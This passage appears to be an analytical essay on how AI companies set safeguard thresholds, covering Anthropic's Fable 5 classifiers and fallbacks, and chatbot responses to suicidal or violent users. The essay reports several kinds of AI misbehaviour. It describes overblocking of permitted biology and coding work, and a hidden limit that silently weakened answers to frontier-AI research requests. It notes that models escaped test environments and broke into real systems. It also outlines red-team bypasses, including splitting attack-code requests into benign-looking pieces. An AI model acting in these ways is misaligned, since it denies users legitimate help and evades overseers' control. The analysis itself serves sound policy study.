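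Loosening the filter for defensive work also carries a risk. Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get attack code from Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, they split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, after a weaker model had supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic thinks weaker models could have done about as well alone. If so, Fable's help added little danger, but the same method might add more with a stronger model.

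### What the company loses

The company's share of the loss from a needless block (*b* in the earlier formula) depends on who was blocked. It is probably high for biologists and programmers who pay for a model and can switch to a competitor's. It is lower for someone with a free account who gives up after one refusal. If a refusal ends up harming a hospital's patients, the company bears almost none of the loss unless a victim or journalist traces the harm to the refused request.

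We would therefore expect companies to correct over-blocking fastest where it annoys paying customers. Anthropic's recent changes fit this prediction. For example, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% in the company's tests. But the changes would also fit a policy of fixing the largest errors first. A better test would be whether companies work as hard to fix mistakes that harm only non-customers.

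## What does the Claude Fable 5 episode of 2026 show?

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 three times in the two months after its launch in June 2026. The first change followed a protest by users, the second followed a government order, and the third came after several weeks of work on a filter. The underlying model stayed the same, so growing abilities cannot explain any of the changes. That makes it easier to separate the possible influences: real danger, a hurry to release the model, government pressure and concern for the company's reputation.

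### A broad filter for an early launch

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It hoped to offer a model this capable to everyone once the safeguards were strong enough. On June 9 it launched a successor in two versions. It gave the restricted group Mythos 5, which didn't have the cybersecurity safeguards, and released Fable 5, the same model with the safeguards on, to the public.

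Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because most requests about biology and chemistry fell back, a biologist would have seen the notice often, while most programmers would rarely have seen it.

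Anthropic made the filters this broad on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a safety margin makes a filter less likely to miss a dangerous request. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and real harm begins at 70. A filter set at 70 would let through a dangerous request that should have scored 75 but scored 60. A filter set at 50, with a 20-point margin, would catch it, but would also block every harmless request scoring between 50 and 70. The margin also weakens jailbreaks. A jailbreak that lowered every score by 15 points would get through only with requests that should have scored below 65, none of which are dangerous. Fable 5's margin was much wider than the margin at any earlier Anthropic launch.

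Anthropic had some evidence of danger, at least in biology. In one test, the model outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although nobody had trained it for the task. Gene therapists use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a harmful virus. The company was no longer certain that blocking a short list of weapons-related questions was enough.

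The fallback also reduced how much legitimate users lost when the filter blocked a request. If Opus 4.8's answer has 80% of the value of Fable 5's, *B* in the threshold formula drops from 1 to 0.2, and with *H* = 99 the right threshold drops from 1% to about 0.2%. A perfectly fair reviewer would therefore choose a broader filter with a fallback than without one.

Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 in June instead of waiting for better filters because it wanted to release the model safely and as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Without those safeguards, it wrote in August, it would have had to hold the model back for weeks or months. Danger does not explain this hurry to launch. Commercial pressure usually pushes a company to block less, but here the hurry led Anthropic to block more, because the broad filter made an early launch acceptable.

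For users, this was probably better than a delay. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 would have used that model anyway if Fable 5 had been delayed, and everyone else got the stronger model early. A fairer criticism is that Anthropic could have had a more accurate filter by June if it had put more people on the problem sooner. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards only in the month before the launch.

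The company also had commercial reasons to hurry. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. According to *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026), the company said the new model beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's on every benchmark. A company earns more from such a lead before its competitors catch up. Anthropic said it aimed to bring the benefits to as many users as possible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

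Outsiders also can't tell how many of the fallbacks were mistakes, because the 5% figure combines harmful and harmless requests and only Anthropic has the logs. Most of the flagged requests were probably harmless, since real attempts at misuse are rare.

Anthropic also added a less visible safeguard at the launch. It began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could spot attacks spread over many requests and find harmless requests that the classifiers had flagged. The company later said this hurt it with customers, which suggests it was willing to make sacrifices for safeguards other than blocking.

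### The safeguard that users could not see

Another safeguard applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but less well than it could have, and the user received no notice. The system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, disclosed this in one paragraph, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on a blog. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

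Anthropic gave a technical reason for hiding the safeguard. In a later post that Willison also quotes, the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard until they find a gap, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic ship quickly "with very few false positives". By the company's account, the less visible measure was therefore also more precise.

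However, hiding a safeguard also prevents the complaints that would reveal its errors. A programmer who gets a weak answer will probably blame the model, or rely on the answer without knowing it is weak. In the formula, *b* falls almost to zero, because the company hears of hardly any of the losses it causes. For the same reason, nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the false positives were as few as the company said.

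Researchers and developers protested within hours of the launch. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". A former Anthropic researcher objected that the restriction would also hinder people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

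Another objection was that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that the frontier would therefore keep advancing, with more power in one company's hands. Fortune (2026) reported that he proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would keep it out of its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. In its system card, Anthropic had defended the restriction by noting that its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and that with the safeguard it would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. A company could offer that defense whether it was protecting its market or worried about danger. The restriction could still have made the world safer if Anthropic does such research more carefully than its competitors, but the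 protesters had little reason to assume that it does.

On June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The danger from such requests had not changed in a day, so public criticism is by far the best explanation for the decision. The company may also have learned from the protest how much customers minded paying for answers it had secretly weakened.

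The number of false positives alone doesn't show which safeguard was better for users, because some false positives do more harm than others. Suppose that, in a million requests, the hidden safeguard wrongly weakened ten answers, and programmers lost an eight-hour day to chasing the errors in each, or 80 hours in total. If a visible safeguard wrongly diverted 300 requests, and programmers lost only five minutes on each because they knew to look for help elsewhere, the total would be 25 hours. These numbers are invented, and the real ones might favor the hidden version.

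### The government order

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered those inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

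The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had so far provided only verbal evidence. It argued that applying this standard to all AI companies would essentially stop them from releasing new models.

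In the same statement, Anthropic defended its safeguards as so strong that "many users have complained that they are overly broad". Such complaints normally give a company a reason to narrow its filters, but Anthropic used them to show the government how careful it had been. A company that expects to defend itself this way has less reason to reduce false positives, although one line in a statement written within hours of the order is weak evidence of a general habit.

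Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do what the report described. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing that other models couldn't already provide.

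Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test because the other models were publicly available. The government and Amazon had the report and worked with Anthropic on the review. The government lifted its controls on June 30, which fits Anthropic's account but might equally reflect what the company had offered in return.

The government may have worried less about this bypass than about what might follow it. Testers in an outside bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole range of dangerous behavior. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief early test, and a minor gap found within days of the launch could be a sign of worse ones. However, according to Anthropic, researchers from the US government's testing center examined both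 the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports their view accurately, weak safeguards are a less likely explanation for the order.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Defense Department had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Politico, officials had also asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. A political motive is therefore possible, but outsiders cannot weigh it against a sincere fear of cyberattacks without seeing the government's evidence.

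Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for this increase.

The new classifier prevented very little harm, according to the company's own findings. It sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities but has its own safeguards. This is the episode's clearest case of a company blocking more than its own estimate of the danger seemed to justify. But the pressure came from a government that could switch off the whole product, not from a safety team that wanted to appear active. Some extra false positives were a small drawback compared with the benefit of restoring the model to all its users, and a company that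 cared only about their welfare might have made the same choice.

Anthropic could also defend the classifier on technical grounds. Requests of this kind fell within the safety margin, and allowing them brings people closer to requests that could do real damage. It is hard to say how much that matters when weaker models will answer the nearby requests.

Anthropic had to consider investors as well as customers. Bove suggests that open hostility from the government, and the risk that it would turn the models off again, could have hindered the company's stock market listing. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models, assign staff to joint work and supply computing power for government testing. It also started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is.

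### Narrowing the biology filter

On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, though no protest or order had prompted the change. Its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate blocked content from allowed content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

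If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as reliably as the old one, nearly all of the fallbacks it eliminated were unnecessary. Ordinary questions had triggered some of them. Anthropic expected the largest improvement for people who wanted to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology.

Professional biologists gained less. They still could not use Fable 5 for drug development because it continued to hand over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Drug research can be hard to distinguish from an attempt to make a poison when a classifier has only the request to go on. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

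Anthropic promised at launch to narrow the filter and did so 59 days later. That fits its claim that waiting for a better filter would have taken weeks or months. Users had access to Fable 5 on only about 40 of those days because of the suspension, so launching early gained them less time than the company had expected.

The update also counts against the idea that a broad filter stays broad because nobody wants to be held responsible for loosening it. The cybersecurity filter had narrowed too by the time Fable 5.1 came out in September. But in both areas, paying customers were complaining and Anthropic had said in advance that its filters were stricter than they should be, so a manager who loosened one would have had little to explain.

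Being switched to a fallback model had also become less of a loss for many users. By August, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5 a score of 90.8% on a test of searching for information, higher than Fable 5's, but Opus 5 remained deliberately weaker in biology.

Outsiders cannot verify the central claim. Anthropic reported that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report how often it missed such research. A company could reach the same 85% by raising the classifier's threshold, which would let through more dangerous requests along with the harmless ones. The detailed work on the rules makes that less likely, but only testing the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous requests would rule it out.

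### Holding models back

By November Anthropic again considered its misuse classifiers inadequate for its newest models, and this time it held the models back. Amodei disclosed the decision on November 30. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

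A more capable model can do more damage, which raises *H* and could make it too risky to rely on even a broad filter. This is the simplest explanation for the change since June, and it is close to Amodei's own. But "not yet at the standard" could mean that the classifiers missed too many dangerous requests or that they blocked too many harmless ones. Missing dangerous requests is a safety concern, but the company might worry about needless blocks because they frustrate customers.

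Anthropic's finances had also changed. In June it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that by the end of November the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. With that money, it could more easily afford to wait.

The company's reputation among safety researchers was also suffering. The Center for AI Safety issued a statement against it the day before its shares began trading, and on the first day of trading more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. If criticism caused the release pause, the pause should have begun after the criticism grew. Outsiders cannot check this because Amodei said only that the pause had begun "recently".

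In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would delay the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees were moving from the teams that advance the company's models to work such as alignment. Dozens had already moved in the months before.

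Amodei had given the broader reasons two months earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. That summer, models from Anthropic and several competitors had escaped their test environments, and some had broken into real systems while pursuing a task.

Amodei's declared strategy also includes concern for reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Those companies then became much more interested in the practice. A delay nobody heard about could not influence anyone this way, so a company can believe in a safety measure and still want the public to notice it.

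The delay does not seem to have hurt the company with investors. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since rumors had circulated over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if investors do reward such announcements, a delay is weaker evidence of how much a company is willing to give up for safety.

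Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

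Anthropic also began an experiment that might matter more. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This is a small step toward the rule Howard proposed in June. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay superintelligence, while Lifland looked at earlier milestones.

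| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI takes over all AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Wait of 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

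The two analyses are not independent, because Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that waits achieve so little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain an extra year or two, and by these estimates even the 60-day wait would fall well short of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a critic who wants AI companies to stop altogether dismisses the 14-day promise as hopelessly inadequate.

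These estimates measure how long dangerous abilities take to arrive, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to make its next model safer and harder to steal. If 100 people spend the six weeks on that, they will do more than 11 person-years of work. The new training date drew most of the headlines, but the transfers could easily do more for safety than the delay, depending on what the staff achieve. Amodei has said the company could delay training again if it is not satisfied with their progress by January.

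## When a user is in distress, do companies block or help?

Safety teams decide what a chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide, though these decisions rarely make headlines the way a postponed model does. The chatbot can end the conversation and give the number of a crisis line. The company can log and count these referrals, and later show them to a court. Or the chatbot can keep talking, decline to discuss methods, and encourage the user to call a friend or a doctor. Even if this prevents a suicide, the transcript won't show that it did, and it may become evidence in a lawsuit if the approach fails.

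A needless block also does more harm here than in most conversations, because it may leave a frightened person alone. In the earlier formula with *H* = 99, if ending a conversation that would have helped does 20 units of harm instead of 1, the right threshold for blocking rises from 1% to about 17%. The company probably bears little of that extra harm, since a family would find it harder to blame a chatbot for a death if the company had cut the conversation short.

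### Clean syringes

Public health workers faced a similar choice over injected drugs. In 1984 a drug users' organization in Amsterdam began exchanging used syringes for clean ones to slow the spread of hepatitis B, and other cities copied the idea when HIV arrived. The exchanges made users less likely to catch a fatal disease, without stopping anyone from using drugs.

The effect of needle exchange is unusually easy to measure in Washington, DC, because the US Congress barred the city from spending even its own tax revenue on it from 1998 until the end of 2007. In *Impact Evaluation of a Policy Intervention for HIV Prevention in Washington, DC*, Ruiz, O'Rourke and Allen (2016) used the earlier trend in HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs to forecast diagnoses if the ban had continued. In the two years after the ban ended, there were 120 fewer cases than forecast. The city was also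 expanding HIV testing in those years, so needle exchange may not account for the whole difference.

It was easy to photograph a city-funded worker handing a syringe to a heroin user, but nobody could identify the 120 people who stayed healthy. In 1998 the US health secretary, Donna Shalala, announced that needle exchange reduced HIV infections without encouraging drug use, but the administration still declined to fund it.

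Health departments count HIV diagnoses, so researchers could eventually estimate the benefit. No AI company appears to have published comparable data on what happens to users after they talk to a chatbot about suicide.

### What companies did after the lawsuits

Character.AI, where users chat with AI characters that other users have created, chose to block. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company came under intense legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). It first limited minors to two hours a day, and the full ban took effect on November 25, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Teenagers could still use the app for other things,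 such as making videos.

OpenAI, sued by the family of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, mostly chose to keep ChatGPT talking to users in distress. In September 2025 it began sending conversations that showed acute distress to a slower model that follows safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). That autumn it let parents link their accounts to their children's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that parents cannot read the conversations but may receive an alert if software and a human reviewer detect signs of acute distress. Adults can nominate someone to receive a similar alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT first tells the user it may notify this person and encourages the user to contact them directly.

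The company then argued against excluding teenagers. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers away from AI to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning or other practical purposes in a given week. On August 18, 2026, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that starts automatically when OpenAI knows or suspects that a user is under 18. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported that the company was still facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people.

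The two companies therefore responded to blame in different ways. Their products may explain much of the difference. Long conversations with invented characters are central to Character.AI's service, whereas a ban at OpenAI would have shut teenagers out of a homework tool. OpenAI's measures are quite visible, even though most of them are forms of help. A company can count alerts to parents as easily as it counts bans, and can announce a new setting on its blog. Companies that want their safety work to be visible may therefore favor any measure they can announce, not only blocking.

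### Changing what the chatbot says

Retraining the model's replies is less visible work, and in October 2025 OpenAI tried to measure it. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing model answers, reviewing replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users were affected and how far the replies improved:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after the GPT-5 update |
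|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users that spring, so 0.15% would be 750,000 people a week. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product with this many users will reach many people in danger, and the figure does not mean that ChatGPT made them suicidal. The estimate is also rough. OpenAI acknowledges that such conversations are so rare that small changes in its detection methods can alter the figures considerably.

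The improvements are good evidence that the company worked on something other than refusals. In one published example, a user believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new model tells the user this is not happening, suggests a way to calm down, offers a crisis number and continues the conversation. But the company defined what counted as a desirable reply. It also tested the model on deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages do not describe ordinary conversations. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

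In May 2026 OpenAI addressed the problem that a question can seem harmless on its own but be dangerous in light of what the user said last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. The rate of safe replies rose by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% on the default model in a separate test of risk spread over several conversations. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many replies were still unsafe. A 50% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes, which suggests that the extra caution did not spread to harmless conversations.

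Outsiders have been less impressed. When ChatGPT for Teens came out, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, supported a separate experience for minors but asked for evidence that the protections worked. Their organization, Common Sense Media, later tested the product, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media and OpenAI both judged replies in their tests, but a reply that an expert likes may still not help the person who reads it.

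### Do hotline messages and refusals help?

Chatbots have handled the most and least risky questions about suicide more consistently than those in between. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered any question in the highest risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. In the middle groups, the level of risk made no reliable difference to whether the chatbots answered. Gemini was much less likely to answer than the other two, so someone asking it for basic facts about suicide might well have been turned away. The study tested isolated questions on older models and did not measure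 whether the answers helped.

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomized trial on Koko, a mental health app where people post about their problems. When software identified a post as a sign of crisis, the app offered the user crisis services. Only 22% said they were very likely to use them. The most common reasons for reluctance were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. A randomly chosen group also received a short automated exchange that addressed reasons like these. A few hours later, they were 23% more likely than the others to report having used a crisis service.

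The trial compared a plain referral with a better one, so it cannot show how much a plain referral achieves. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and the researchers did not measure suicide attempts. Still, the trial suggests that a company should do more than show a helpline number. A user who just wants to chat will get little from a message that gives the number and ends the conversation.

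A company can cite hotline messages in its own defense. In its November 2025 answer to the family's lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed the 16-year-old to seek help more than 100 times. The family alleges that the chatbot also gave him information about methods. One case cannot show whether such messages work in general, since nobody hears about the users who called a hotline. But the count is far more useful to a lawyer than to a clinician, who would want to know why repeated messages had not been enough.

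There is more evidence about what happens when a company takes a chatbot away. Do and colleagues identified 30 cases in which companies closed, changed or restricted chatbots that people used for companionship, including Character.AI's ban on minors. Safety or compliance was a reason in half of them. For the 19 cases with enough data, the researchers used software to detect signs of distress in about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, and compared the trends with those in three unrelated communities. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking rose immediately after the change. Several kinds of distress rose more when people lost something that had sustained the relationship, or when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations. Companies offered no practical help in 22 of the 30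 cases.

This is a reason to take the harm from a block seriously, but it doesn't show how many people were hurt. Distressed users may have posted more often without becoming more distressed, and software trained to detect suicidal language might have flagged people mourning a chatbot that had "died". The average includes companies that ran out of money as well as those that acted for safety. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether people recovered or ended up better off without the chatbot.

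No study seems to have followed suicidal users to compare the effects of a refusal with those of a supportive conversation, or checked whether Character.AI's ban changed how many young people harmed themselves. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether blocking does more damage than it prevents in these cases.

### The case for blunt limits

Better replies may not be enough if safeguards weaken during long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes missed content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

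Even a safeguard that never weakens will eventually fail if a conversation is long enough. Suppose each reply to a suicidal user has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. The chance of at least one dangerous reply is about 10% over 100 replies and 63% over 1,000. A time limit reduces that risk without anyone having to predict which reply will be dangerous. OpenAI later reported more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations, which is a large improvement but still allows failures in up to one in 20 of those tests.

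For minors, the danger may lie in the relationship itself. Character.AI said, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that it imposed its ban because open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content controls worked. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers or concern them. The posts described comfort and a safe place to practice difficult conversations, but also dependence, neglected schoolwork and withdrawal from other people. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. Kinder and more attentive replies could worsen this dependence, so a company might have to restrict the conversation to reduce the harm. Because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, their study cannot show how common these problems are.

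An age limit works only if it keeps minors out. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's enforcement as weak, since users can get in by giving a false age. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) warns that OpenAI's age prediction also has limits. A teenager who passes for an adult also loses any protections the company designed for teenagers.

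Whether a ban reduces risk more than a safer version for teenagers depends partly on where the banned teenagers go. In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers, each would face one unit of risk from an unprotected chatbot, and a version for teenagers would halve that, for a total of 50. If a ban keeps out 70 and the other 30 lie about their age to use the unprotected chatbot, the total is 30, and the ban is better. If 30 of the 70 then move to another company's unprotected chatbot, the total rises to 60, and the ban is worse. Character.AI can count the accounts it closes but cannot see where their owners go.

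Companies can also make a limit less distressing by warning users first. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they had some warning before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Character.AI gave minors about four weeks' notice, while a company that cuts off a distressed user mid-conversation gives no warning.

### When to call the police

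OpenAI has treated users who may harm themselves differently from those who may harm others. In September 2025, it directed suicidal users to crisis lines and, to protect their privacy, did not report them to the police, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025). It sent threats against other people to human reviewers, who could alert the police if they judged a threat to be imminent.

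Three months earlier, those reviewers had handled the account of an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, after OpenAI's software flagged it. Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that has sued OpenAI, and its page relies on press reports. OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later, on February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people and then herself.

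The ban was the more visible measure, but as far as anyone can tell it did nothing to reduce the danger, and OpenAI learned after the shooting that the user had also had a second account. Yet the company had a defensible reason to be cautious about involving the police. It told a Canadian newspaper that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. Outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, because the conversations are not public. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September and that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the conversations.

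OpenAI loosened its rules for alerting the police, but by its own account it made the main change before the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26 that OpenAI had changed its criteria several months earlier. It had stopped expecting users to discuss a target, a method and a time before it would consider a threat credible and imminent. According to the letter, OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. The letter doesn't attribute the change to a specific event or mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria.

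The shooting and the reaction to it prompted a second set of changes. After The Wall Street Journal revealed what OpenAI had known, ministers summoned the company and threatened to change the law quickly if OpenAI did not improve, according to The Logic. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised in a letter to provide a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in the company's automated systems. The letter says ministers had asked for the police contact. Public blame plainly sped up these promises, although they also address failures in the case.

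OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many led to an arrest. One case that OpenAI cited as a success involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put an innocent man in custody.

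In October OpenAI also moved closer to blocking. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's plans to let ChatGPT automatically end a conversation when a user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and to pause the account if this keeps happening. ChatGPT will also limit the practical information about weapons it gives teenagers, even those who show no sign of violent intent. Ending the conversation stops a user from rehearsing an attack with the chatbot, but it also ends any chance of calming them down and may send them to a service that nobody monitors. OpenAI has not published data on whether these risks outweigh the benefit.

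OpenAI promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. It has not committed to publishing how many conversations it ends, how many users it wrongly treats as minors, or how many referrals turn out to be mistaken. The public knows only that OpenAI made 200 referrals, whereas judges at least ruled on the care applications that followed the Baby P scandal.

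## How could the incentives be changed?

In the threshold formula, a reviewer blocks too much or too little when *a*, their share of the harm from a miss, is out of proportion to *b*, their share of the harm from a needless block. If staff block too much, their company can weigh needless blocks more heavily or treat honest misses more leniently. If they block too little, it should do the reverse. Many companies probably have both problems in different parts of the business, so they have to measure both errors before they change the incentives.

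### Counting both kinds of error

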